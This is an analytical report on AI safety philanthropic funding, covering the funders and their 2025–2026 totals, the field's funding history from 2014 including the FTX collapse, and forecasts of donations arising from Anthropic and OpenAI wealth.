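# Whether AI safety funding will grow, and the reasons it may not

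## What AI safety funding is and who provides it

AI safety funding is money for reducing severe harm from advanced AI through technical research, policy work or training people. These harms include AI systems escaping human control and people using AI to build weapons or seize power. Most of the money is grants from philanthropists to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers, and the grants vary widely in size. Coefficient Giving (2026), in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports a $160m grant to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, according to a running digest of who gives what by the small funding platform Manifund, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*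 (2026).

The figures in that digest, last updated on 1 November 2026, add up to about $0.57bn for 2025 and an expected $1.85bn for 2026. More than half of the money in both years comes through Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provide most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures.

Many people in the field expect total AI safety funding to keep climbing steeply, mainly because the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have become extremely valuable and some of their shareholders have promised to give away much of their wealth. The other reason is growing interest from the public and governments. But there are many steps between a rise in a share price and a researcher's salary, and the money can stall at any of them.

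### What to count

In this report, AI safety funding means grants and donations to organizations outside the AI companies, unless stated otherwise. This excludes in-house safety research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is hard to measure because it overlaps with ordinary product work. It also excludes what governments spend on their own institutes.

Governments also fund AI safety, though they add less than some accounts suggest. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, records $159m from the UK's AI Security Institute, $74m from ARIA (a British agency for high-risk research) and about $76m from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation together. According to the dataset, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. This is doubtful, because the dataset counts only itemised grants and its government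 total is about $309m over several years. Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $519m to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 2025.

The same dataset includes about $268m of venture capital for safety startups. Investors expect a profit on this money, but it pays for some of the same work as donations. Coefficient has made this category harder to classify. It now invests in AI and biosecurity companies itself and, Manifund reports, donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants stay free of any financial interest.

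Gifts in kind raise a similar difficulty. The chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing time that it values at $250m over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At $50m a year, that would make Nvidia one of the larger donors in the field, but Manifund leaves the commitment out of the table.

Political donations are missing too. They go to candidates and campaign groups instead of charities, and US donors can't deduct campaign contributions or gifts to political advocacy groups from their taxes, according to a reader's correction on the news site Transformer. A donor who moves $1m from a research nonprofit to an election campaign therefore lowers AI safety funding in the narrow sense, even if the purpose is the same.

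### How wealth turns into grants

The wealth philanthropists hold is often confused with the amount they give each year. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370bn of new philanthropic assets. In the same interview, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, supposed that the owners spend 10% of this a year, which would provide about $40bn annually for all causes, with some fraction going to AI safety. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from gross assets and reduces the total based on how much owners can sell, how fast they pay out and which causes they choose.

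A pledge is a promise to give, which may or may not be legally binding and usually sets no date. The most important is the founders' pledge, in which Anthropic's seven co-founders said they will give away 80% of their wealth. A lock-up bars insiders from selling their shares for a period, often about six months, after a company first lists on an exchange. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account from which the donor can't take money back. In the United States, the donor gets the tax deduction immediately, but no rule sets a deadline for the money to reach a working charity.

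A donor can keep a pledge and still provide far less AI safety funding each year than the amount pledged. Suppose an employee owns $10m of shares and pledges half. After the lock-up, the employee moves $5m into a donor-advised fund and pays out 10% of it a year, with a third of each payout going to AI safety. The $5m pledge then produces about $167,000 a year of AI safety funding.

The employee may also let someone else choose the recipient. A regranting fund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who pick projects on their own judgment, often quickly. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start a research group called Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160m. Manifund was raising money for the programme when it published this example, so it chose a success. The example still shows that money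 can pass through more than one funder before it is spent.

Many of these donors come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the causes where money does the most good. Berger describes its goal to Smith as "using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible", and concedes that the name has taken "a lot of reputational hits". The movement brought money to AI safety long before most philanthropists had heard of the field. It also backs global health and farm animal welfare, so a donor with effective altruist views may not fund AI safety. Coefficient expects to give about $2bn in 2026 across all its causes, roughly half of it for AI.

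### The funders in late 2026

The table gives the figures from Manifund, with a note on what each 2026 number rests on.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate; in June it was finalising more than $130m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
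| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | "Up to" $100m across all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Year-end plan; more than $60m by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
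| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11m | Grants so far, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Grants so far, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Estimate |
| Sum | $566m | $1,852m | |

Few of these organisations are traditional foundations funded by one rich person. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors and guides their giving. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses money from major AI companies and their staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has long given, has part-time evaluators recommend grants. Lightcone Commons is a new and faster version of the same process. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, differs from the others because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and has only just begun giving in this area.

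On these figures, Coefficient provided 72% of the total in 2025 and will provide 54% in 2026. The total more than triples, and funding from other sources grows more than fivefold, from $157m to $852m. If the figures are right, the field is quickly becoming less dependent on a single funder.

### How far to trust the totals

It may well be wrong, since estimates differ even for Coefficient's grants in 2025, a year that is over. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, credits Coefficient's technical safety team alone with more than $150m of grants. Coefficient itself reports $351m for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The table's $409m is the sum of two public grant lists, one of which is for a fund covering global catastrophic risks in general. Those lists omit some grants and change as Coefficient redates others.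 All three figures are defensible, and the largest is nearly three times the smallest.

The row giving Coefficient's 2026 funding as $1bn is now more likely to be too low than too high. Coefficient Giving's September post lists more than $1bn for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and counts biosecurity separately, at over $150m so far this year. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants there, had already written of about $1bn in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, with more to come from other donors whom Coefficient advises (Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Two other sources suggest that less than $1bn is for AI. Manifund's profile describes the $1bn as money for catastrophic risks generally, and a Coefficient Giving job advertisement gives around $1bn for AI and biosecurity together.

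For the other funders, the risk is that estimates are too high. In July the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 funding at $350m by doubling the first half-year's rise in a running total on Longview's website. By November the estimate had fallen to $200m because Manifund had switched to a different web page, not because the grants had changed. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of AI safety grants by 1 November. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20m a year for AI safety, but as far as Manifund can tell, the money never came. Estimates are sometimes too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round came to $63m, compared with its own estimate of $14m to $28m.

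A more cautious estimate excludes the OpenAI Foundation, holds Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels, and includes only $60m for Astralis, the amount it had raised by August. The 2026 total then falls to about $1.35bn, which is still 2.4 times the 2025 figure. But Coefficient's share goes back up to 74%, so the diversification disappears.

An independent estimate on the discussion forum LessWrong is close to this, at about $1.6bn in donations to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, of which Coefficient would provide $1.2bn, or 75%. It also has the total growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. That rate is hard to reconcile with the table, because it would imply $1bn in 2025, nearly twice Manifund's sum. The rate may be an average over a longer period, or the estimate may include donors who appear on no list. Either way, the evidence suggests that donations in 2026 will total between $1.3bn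 and $1.9bn, with Coefficient providing between half and three quarters.

Double counting is a smaller problem, at least where it can be traced. BlueDot both gives grants and receives them from Coefficient. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Moskovitz personally put $29m into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, 46% of the recommended total, and about $5m into Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient's row already includes those sums, the table counts them twice. If it doesn't, the row understates how much of the field depends on one couple's fortune. The overlaps visible in Manifund's digest total around $50m, under 3% of the 2026 sum. Outsiders can't tell how often two advisers, such as Longview and Coefficient, both take credit for the same donor's gift.

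Some of the money in the table isn't for AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recipients by their work and classified about 86% of the money as AI, so counting only that share would cut the fund's row by about $5m. Macroscopic's $100m also has to cover animal welfare. Manifund's database, Trace, has more than 4,900 grants, but even a database that large can't settle how much goes to AI safety, because Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses.

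Timing matters more than any of this for judging growth, because funders usually record a grant in full in the year they approve it, even when it pays for several years of work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced the commitments that a research nonprofit had won during 2025, and named five principal supporters. According to the Longterm Wiki (2026), which reproduces Coefficient's grant records, $28.7m of this was a single Coefficient grant spread over three years. Adding FAR.AI's announcement to the funders' totals would count that grant twice, and treating it as a yearly budget would overstate annual funding about threefold.

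The same thing is happening on a larger scale in 2026. Coefficient has approved more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Together the grants add $138m to total commitments but only about $58m a year to what the two organisations can spend. Coefficient committed $352m in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Multi-year grants made in 2026 also cover spending in later years, so commitments could drop in 2027 while the organisations' actual spending kept rising.

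### What it would mean for funding to grow

People who argue about whether funding will grow often mean different things by growth. Some mean growth relative to spending on AI development, because they think more powerful systems, arriving faster, need more people checking them. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), the notes for a talk by the head of the platform, put AI spending at 100 to 1,000 times safety spending and quoted an estimate that the cost of the largest training runs grows two to five times a year. Suppose safety grants grow 1.6 times a year and AI spending doubles. Safety funding would then shrink relative to AI spending by a fifth each year, and by more than a third over two years, even though people in the field would experience a boom. The speaker expected the ratio to improve as more people recognized the risks.

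Others mean growth relative to the field's absorptive capacity, which is the amount that grantmakers and recipient organisations can use well in a year. Muehlhauser writes that when Coefficient hires one grantmaker fewer than it planned, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. On this measure, the money available could double without leaving the field better off, because the extra would wait in donor-advised funds. Funding can also rise in dollars and still feel scarce to applicants if the number of good organisations grows faster than grants do.

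Here, flat funding means yearly AI safety grants in 2028 that are no higher, after inflation, than in 2026. With inflation at 3% a year, grants in 2028 would have to exceed $1.96bn to count as growth if the 2026 total is $1.85bn, or $1.43bn if it is the cautious $1.35bn. A 2028 total of $1.7bn would therefore count as growth against the lower 2026 figure but as flat funding against the higher one.

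## How funding rose and fell from 2014 to 2026

In 2014 the whole field of AI safety spent about $1.75m, less than many single grants today. By 2024 funders were giving at least $111m a year, so funding had grown by an average of about 50% a year. The one clear fall came in 2023, after the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX shut down the field's most ambitious new funder.

### The yearly figures

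Nobody has measured funding consistently across the whole period. The best source for the first years is *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), by Sebastian Farquhar. In 2014, almost all the work was done at two institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, and spending had nearly quadrupled to $6.6m.

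Farquhar tried to count money when people did the work rather than when a funder announced a grant. For one large set of grants awarded in 2015, he assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016 and the rest later. He also included safety researchers at AI companies, whom a count of grants leaves out, and guessed that each cost $300,000. Several researchers had just moved from nonprofits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and he warned that their higher salaries raised the total without adding much research.

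*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) adds up grants from funders' databases by the year they were awarded, and leaves out AI companies' own safety teams. An update in January 2025 extended the count through 2024.

The figure between these two series, $9m for 2017, is shaky. McAleese attributes it to Farquhar's article, but the article gives only a forecast of $10.5m for that year. The figure most likely comes from Critch's *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment*, which used Farquhar's database and found about $5m a year for technical research and $4m for related work. Counting grants gives a much higher total for 2017. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $30m to OpenAI and $3.75m to MIRI that year, which together is nearly four times the $9m.

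| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $1.75m | Spending, from Farquhar |
| 2015 | $3.3m | Spending, including AI companies |
| 2016 | $6.6m | Spending, including AI companies |
| 2017 | about $9m | Critch's tally of Farquhar's data |
| 2019 | $40m | Estimate based on Open Philanthropy's grants |
| 2020 | $10m to $50m | Earlier estimates that McAleese collected |
| 2022 | $107m to $125m | Grants by four large funders |
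| 2023 | $80m | Grants by the three that were left |
| 2024 | $111m | Grants by those three, plus smaller and public programmes |

The $111m total for 2024 is probably too low. It includes $63.6m from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but Coefficient's own figures are $519m for 2024 and 2025 together and $351m for 2025 alone. That leaves $168m for 2024, which would raise the year's total to about $216m.

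With Coefficient's own figures for both years, total funding rises from $216m to a little over $500m in 2025. That is very fast growth, though less than two and a half times as much. The 2025 figures in Manifund's digest add up to more than $550m, which looks like a fivefold jump on $111m, but much of that apparent jump comes from analysts counting more kinds of grant.

### Why single years mislead

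Funding totals usually count a multi-year grant in full in the year it is approved, so steady funding can look like a series of booms and crashes. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11m over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. A count by award date shows $11m in 2021 and nothing for the next four years, even if the group spends $2.2m a year.

A few grants of this kind make the yearly totals swing wildly. A list of grants posted under McAleese's article, most of them Open Philanthropy's, totals $43m in 2017, $4m in 2018, $64m in 2019, $20m in 2020 and $91m in 2021. Three-year averages are more believable, at $17m for 2015–2017, $37m for 2017–2019 and $58m for 2019–2021. The yearly figures would mean that the field lost 90% of its funding in 2018 and then grew fifteenfold in 2019.

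*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the funder's yearly totals for 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9m a year but explains only 42% of the variation, and with seven data points the trend isn't statistically significant. A one-third fall in a single year's total is therefore not enough to show that money has run short, but there is plenty of other evidence of a shortage in 2023.

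### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the best-known young donor in effective altruism. His foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to distribute at least $100m that year and said it could in principle distribute up to $1bn. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2022 came to a little over $70m.

In its June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed 262 grants and investments worth about $132m, after roughly four months. It had given more than 100 regrantors budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The regrantors had made 168 grants, worth $31m in total. An open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. More than half the money, $73m, went to 25 grants that the fund's own staff had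 found.

Only $20m of the $132m was for AI, less than the fund gave to biological risks or to building up effective altruism. McAleese puts the fund's AI safety grants by August at about $32m, somewhat more than a quarter of what the four large funders gave to AI safety in 2022. The field therefore never depended on FTX as heavily as on Open Philanthropy. But people were making plans around the money they expected in later years, potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year across all long-term causes.

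The fund's total giving is uncertain. Fortune (2022) reports $160m of awards by 1 September. A higher figure, $190m, adds about $30m of regrants, but the June total already included regrants, so this may count them twice. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a later essay on the period, gives a range of $150m to $200m. These figures are all for awards, some of which the fund paid in instalments. That autumn, the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent, gave a figure of $90m for the fund. If that was the amount paid out, 40% to 55% of the awarded money was never paid.

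The speed of the spending worried people even before the collapse. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes a forum post from April 2022 about applicants who boasted of faking an interest in a cause to get a grant, and about a programme offering teenagers $50,000 with no conditions. Several other widely read posts that spring made similar complaints. The essay expresses regret that the discussion stopped when the money did, before anyone had worked out how a community built on trust should handle sudden wealth.

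FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned as the company collapsed. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

### Clawbacks

Some recipients then had to give money back. US law lets a bankrupt company's estate reclaim, or "claw back", certain payments made before the bankruptcy, including gifts, so that creditors can share them. Payments made in the three months before the filing were especially vulnerable to clawback, so McAleese left out grants made after the start of August.

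The FTX group had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and the estate's lawyers went after the largest first. By 2024 they had recovered about $70m from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the court-appointed examiner, quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*. The $70m covers every cause, and the share from AI safety groups is unknown. The lawyers decided that the smallest gifts weren't worth the cost of recovery, but many people who had received less than $50,000 still got letters demanding repayment.

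One of the larger settlements involved Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organisations. A commenter in *Habryka's Quick takes* says the estate got back all of its 2022 transfers and effectively dropped its claims to those from 2018 and 2019. The two-year deadline for new US claims passed in November 2024. According to the Longterm Wiki, recipients are probably safe if the estate hadn't sued them by then and they hadn't agreed to extend the deadline.

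So for up to two years, a careful organisation might not have dared to spend a grant from FTX. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) relayed a Reuters report that some university researchers had lost funds they were promised, while others were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

### The shortage of 2023

For years grantmakers in the field had said that they had more money than good projects. In July 2023 the researcher John Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that this had reversed "within the past month or two". Wentworth wasn't a grantmaker and relied mostly on word of mouth, but several people who knew the numbers agreed in the comments. The Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit FAR and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, all said they could use more money.

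Grant applications also far exceeded the money available. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme financed mostly by Jaan Tallinn, had $5m to give. About 600 applicants asked it for roughly $150m, or $350m if it funded them in full. Many of those applications were surely weak. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was better placed to judge quality, estimated in September that it would be short by $450,000 a month for the next six months.

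People noticed the funding shortage only in mid-2023, although FTX had failed the previous November. A commenter on Wentworth's post offers a plausible explanation for the delay. FTX money, and the promise of more, had increased demand for grants by drawing new people into the field and prompting new projects. When that money vanished, other funders covered part of the loss. Several grant rounds then opened at about the same time the following summer, and the new arrivals applied to all of them, as did organisations still trying to replace lost FTX grants.

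Total funding also fell, though by less than the mood at the time suggested. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave between $107m and $125m to AI safety. The range is wide because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $18m for that year covers all its causes, not only AI safety. In 2023 the three remaining funders gave about $80m, roughly a quarter to a third less.

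FTX's collapse removed $32m of this, but Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants also fell, from over $70m to $46m. That drop may reflect the timing of grants, since its yearly totals vary widely. FTX's collapse may also have contributed to it, since a commenter on Wentworth's post recalls Open Philanthropy saying it had raised its standards for grants because there was less money overall. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made up some of the difference by giving about $30m to AI safety in 2023.

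Funding recovered more slowly than the yearly totals suggest. The rise from $80m in 2023 to $111m in 2024 came almost entirely from counting more funders, such as the US National Science Foundation ($10m) and a one-off OpenAI grant programme ($9.9m). The three funders counted in 2023 gave $81m in 2024, almost the same as the year before. Coefficient's broader figures suggest that funding was stronger in 2024, but there is no comparable figure for 2022.

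Open Philanthropy's staff said in 2023 that their problem was a lack of people to assess grants. In September, it had one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. Its grants averaged about $1.3m in 2022, compared with $38,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, so its money didn't easily reach people seeking small grants. An established organisation could still raise $1m while an independent researcher struggled to raise $10,000.

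EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds expects a lot of money to arrive soon and believes the field has too few organisations to use it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Funding forecasts based on money that donors held or had promised were mostly too high, while linear extrapolations from past grants were far too low, at least for 2025 and 2026.

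In mid-2021, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46bn to effective altruism. Many people read this as a sign of how much funding was coming, though Todd was estimating wealth at the time and didn't present the figure as a forecast of grants. Roughly a third of the $46bn was the fortune of FTX's founders, which was worthless 16 months later.

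Expected funding also mostly failed to appear in a less famous case that involved no fraud. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received cryptocurrency with a nominal value of $665m. Commenters on McAleese's overview expected the institute to become a major funder, giving $30m to $50m a year. McAleese estimates its 2024 grants at $5m, less than 1% of the gift's nominal value.

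New donors were also slow to appear. In autumn 2023 traders on Manifold, a site for betting play money on future events, put a 45% chance on a new donor giving at least $50m to long-term or existential-risk causes by the end of 2024 and being expected to keep giving that much each year. On the available evidence none did, the outcome traders had thought slightly more likely. No newcomer in McAleese's table for 2024 gave even $10m to AI safety. Longview, the adviser most likely to know of private gifts, directed over $60m in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so its clients together gave less than about $30m in 2024. A large gift for work on another existential risk, or a large unpublished gift, could still have met the terms.

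Longview very roughly expected $20m to $100m of additional AI safety donations in 2024. The new programmes visible that year, from OpenAI and an industry safety fund, add up to about $13m, so the total fell short of that range unless private donors gave at least about $7m more.

Forecasts over a few months were more accurate. In July 2023 McAleese projected that the main funders would give about 30% less that year than in 2022, with $50m coming from Open Philanthropy. Other analysts expected Open Philanthropy to give closer to $60m, because it had already made about $36m of grants by the end of July. Open Philanthropy's final figure was $46m.

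Estimates of AI safety funding can differ so much that the same forecast looks too high by one and too low by another. A reader of McAleese's overview predicted that Open Philanthropy would provide $80m in 2024. That was a quarter higher than McAleese's count, but less than half of the $168m that Coefficient's own figures imply.

Linear extrapolation gave the least accurate projection of 2026 funding. Funding grew by an average of $13m a year in McAleese's data, and adding two years of that growth to the $111m for 2024 gives $137m for 2026. Even the cautious total for 2026, $1.35bn, is about ten times that, a gap too large to be explained by disagreements over what to count. Extrapolating percentage growth comes closer but is still too low. At the decade's average of 50% a year, $111m in 2024 would have become $250m by 2026, or $490m if the true 2024 figure was $216m.

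Manifold's traders were more confident about new wealth than about new gifts, giving an 86% chance that effective altruism would have at least one new billionaire by the end of 2026. This has very probably happened. Anthropic's seven co-founders have since become billionaires and pledged most of their wealth to charity, and several have long-standing ties to the movement, though not all of them would call themselves effective altruists. The traders also gave a 41% chance of ten or more such billionaires. That outcome depends on whether early employees and investors qualify.

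## Forecasts of a large increase and how they are calculated

The most detailed forecast is that new donors will give almost $7bn a year to AI safety from 2028, compared with the $1.3bn to $1.9bn that all funders will give in 2026. Like Todd's $46bn estimate in 2021, it starts from what donors own and have promised, which has been a poor guide to giving before. But the sums are now so large that funding could still grow a lot even if the forecast is badly wrong.

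### Ransohoff's $370bn for all causes

Many of the numbers in the press come from one essay. In May, Nan Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up the charitable wealth tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, using the companies' valuations at the time:

- The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of a company worth $850bn, or about $220bn.
- Anthropic's seven founders owned about 13% of a company worth $900bn and had pledged 80% of their wealth, which comes to about $90bn.
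- Anthropic's employees had put or promised about $60bn into donor-advised funds, encouraged by the company's offer to match their donations.

The total is about $370bn. Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, then assumed the owners would want to spend 10% of it a year, which gives $37bn. For the top of the range, Ransohoff assumed that both companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year, which gives $111bn. The essay rounds this to about $100bn. Americans give around $600bn a year to charity, so even $37bn a year would add about 6%.

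The asset figures were reasonable for May. Ransohoff says the founders could own 12% to 18% of Anthropic, so 13% is near the low end. The employee figure is based on an outside estimate of $20bn to $40bn, made when Anthropic was worth $350bn. Scaling that estimate to a $900bn valuation gives $51bn to $103bn, and Ransohoff again chose a number near the low end. In a July discussion, published in edited form as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger put the total at perhaps $400bn.

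The 10% figure is much less certain. Ransohoff defends it by noting that foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Berger called it "not a crazy assumption". The other speaker, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, objected that the wealthy have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, even when public campaigns urged them to give more. At that rate, $370bn would produce $3.7bn to $5.6bn a year for all causes.

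Reich's comparison isn't quite fair, because the 1% to 1.5% appears to be the share that rich people give out of everything they own, while the $370bn covers only what the owners have set aside or promised. But the founders still own their shares personally, and until they move them into a charity or a donor-advised fund, Reich's rate may be the better guide to what they will give.

The OpenAI Foundation is a bigger problem for the calculation, because it holds 59% of the assets. To spend 10% of its stake, it would have to give away $22bn a year. Reich said its pledge for 2026 is $1bn, which is less than half a percent of the stake. A new foundation needs time to increase its giving, but this one would have to increase it more than twentyfold to reach 10%. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation, which in the United States must pay out 5% a year. If the foundation pays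 5% and everyone else pays 10%, Ransohoff's $37bn falls to $26bn.

Reich himself gave a reason to expect faster spending than in the past. Many of these donors believe that AI will transform the world within 10 or 20 years. Some expect that the resulting abundance will leave less need for charity, and many think the most dangerous period will come before it. Donors who believe this should spend quickly. Berger likewise expects "historically large increases in the speed and scale of giving" in areas such as AI safety.

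The valuations have changed since May. With Anthropic at $1.5tn, the founders' pledge would be worth $156bn and the employees' money $100bn, which raises the total to about $476bn. However, Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at only $130bn, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500bn. That figure may be out of date, but if it is right, the total is $386bn, close to Ransohoff's original figure.

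Olson also reports a source of money that Anthropic announced too late for any of these forecasts to include. In October the company said it would put 5% of its own shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75bn if the company were valued at $1.5tn. The fund may add little to AI safety grants, because Anthropic named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use and said its safety research would continue inside the company.

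Ransohoff's estimate has spread so widely that it can look like a consensus, but none of the figures below is a new calculation. The Next Web traces the $40bn a year quoted by Berger and others to this one essay. The $370bn in Smith's interview with Berger also matches it. The blog series around the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) uses the range of $37bn to $100bn to argue for more spending on vaccines.

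### Chuzeville's $6.84bn for AI safety

Chuzeville built a model in July to get from total wealth to AI safety funding. It multiplies four things together:

*yearly AI safety funding = assets × share the owner can sell × share paid out each year × share going to AI safety*

The base case gives $0.41bn in 2027, $6.84bn in 2028 and about the same every year until 2035. The whole increase comes in 2028 because Chuzeville assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders will be able to sell far more of their shares that year. He calls the result a scenario and not a forecast, and he thinks the field could responsibly use only $0.92bn in 2028.

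In the model, the OpenAI Foundation's $221.5bn produces $3.17bn a year for AI safety, or 1.4% of its assets, while the founders' $78.3bn produces $3.68bn, or 4.7%. A dollar of founder wealth therefore produces more than three times as much AI safety funding as a dollar of the foundation's assets.

Even if the founders and the foundation could sell all their holdings and paid out 10% a year, those rates would require the founders to direct 47% of their giving to AI safety and the foundation 14%. Lower payouts would require higher percentages. The foundation's $3.17bn is about 13 times its AI safety grants in 2026, as estimated by Manifund.

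Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. Each percentage point of Anthropic that the founders own is worth about $326m a year in the model, which implies that Chuzeville assumes they own about 11%. Using Ransohoff's 13% would add more than $500m a year, nearly as much as the entire field received in 2025 by Manifund's count.

Chuzeville's 2027 figure of $0.41bn is implausibly low as a total for that year. Funding would have to fall by 70% to 80% from its 2026 level, and nothing suggests that it will. The figure is low partly because he counts only what he calls strict AI safety. His starting point for 2025 is $0.22bn, about 39% of Manifund's total for that year.

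If the strict definition covers the same share in 2026, the comparable total for that year is $0.52bn to $0.72bn, which is much closer to $0.41bn but still above it. The strict definition explains roughly 80% to 90% of the gap.

The rest probably comes from leaving out existing funders. Chuzeville's main result adds up only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. It seems to leave out Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and all the other current donors. He also estimates that Anthropic's employees have $10.9bn in charitable money, but doesn't include it in the yearly result.

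His figures make more sense as new money on top of existing grants. This reading also changes his most striking number, a 31-fold rise between 2025 and 2028, because he gets it by dividing new money from two sources by the old total from all funders. If current funders keep giving what they give in 2026, strict AI safety funding would reach about $7.5bn in 2028, or 10 to 14 times the 2026 level. That would still be much faster growth than the field has ever had.

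### The LessWrong estimate of 7% of Anthropic

The LessWrong post that put 2026 donations at $1.6bn also contains a forecast of how much of Anthropic will end up paying for good AI safety work. The author is very probably Zach Stein-Perlman, whose forum profile lists "prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy", the same work that the author describes. (Longtermist giving aims to protect the long-run future.)

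The author divides Anthropic's shares among three groups of owners and guesses what percentage of each group's holding will go to AI safety work that the author considers good. The last column below shows the dollar amounts if Anthropic is worth $1.5tn.

| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Part that funds good AI safety work | Share of the company | At $1.5tn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% | $26bn |
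| Staff | about 25% | 14% | 3.5% | $53bn |
| Investors | about 65% | 3.5% | 2.3% | $34bn |
| Sum | 100% | | 7.5% | $112bn |

The author calculates the investors' 3.5% by guessing that AI safety philanthropists hold 5% of the investors' shares and will donate 70% of that well. The author then lowers the 7.5% to 7%, which is $105bn at a valuation of $1.5tn, or $63bn at the $900bn that Ransohoff used.

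The forecast depends most on Anthropic's value, because everything else is multiplied by it. Among the guesses about people, the staff's 14% has the largest effect. Halving it would lower the forecast by $26bn, compared with $17bn for halving the philanthropists' share of investor holdings and $13bn for halving the founders' 17%. On these numbers, employees will provide twice as much as the founders, who get most of the press coverage.

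Anthropic says that roughly half of its employees take part in its donation matching, according to Olson. Early hires could get three dollars from the company for every dollar they gave. The LessWrong post assumes that staff have pledged 65% of their shares. These figures are consistent if early employees, who had the better offer and probably hold more shares each, were more likely to sign up. But for 14% of all staff shares to fund good safety work, more than a fifth of the pledged money must go to it, and that fraction is a guess.

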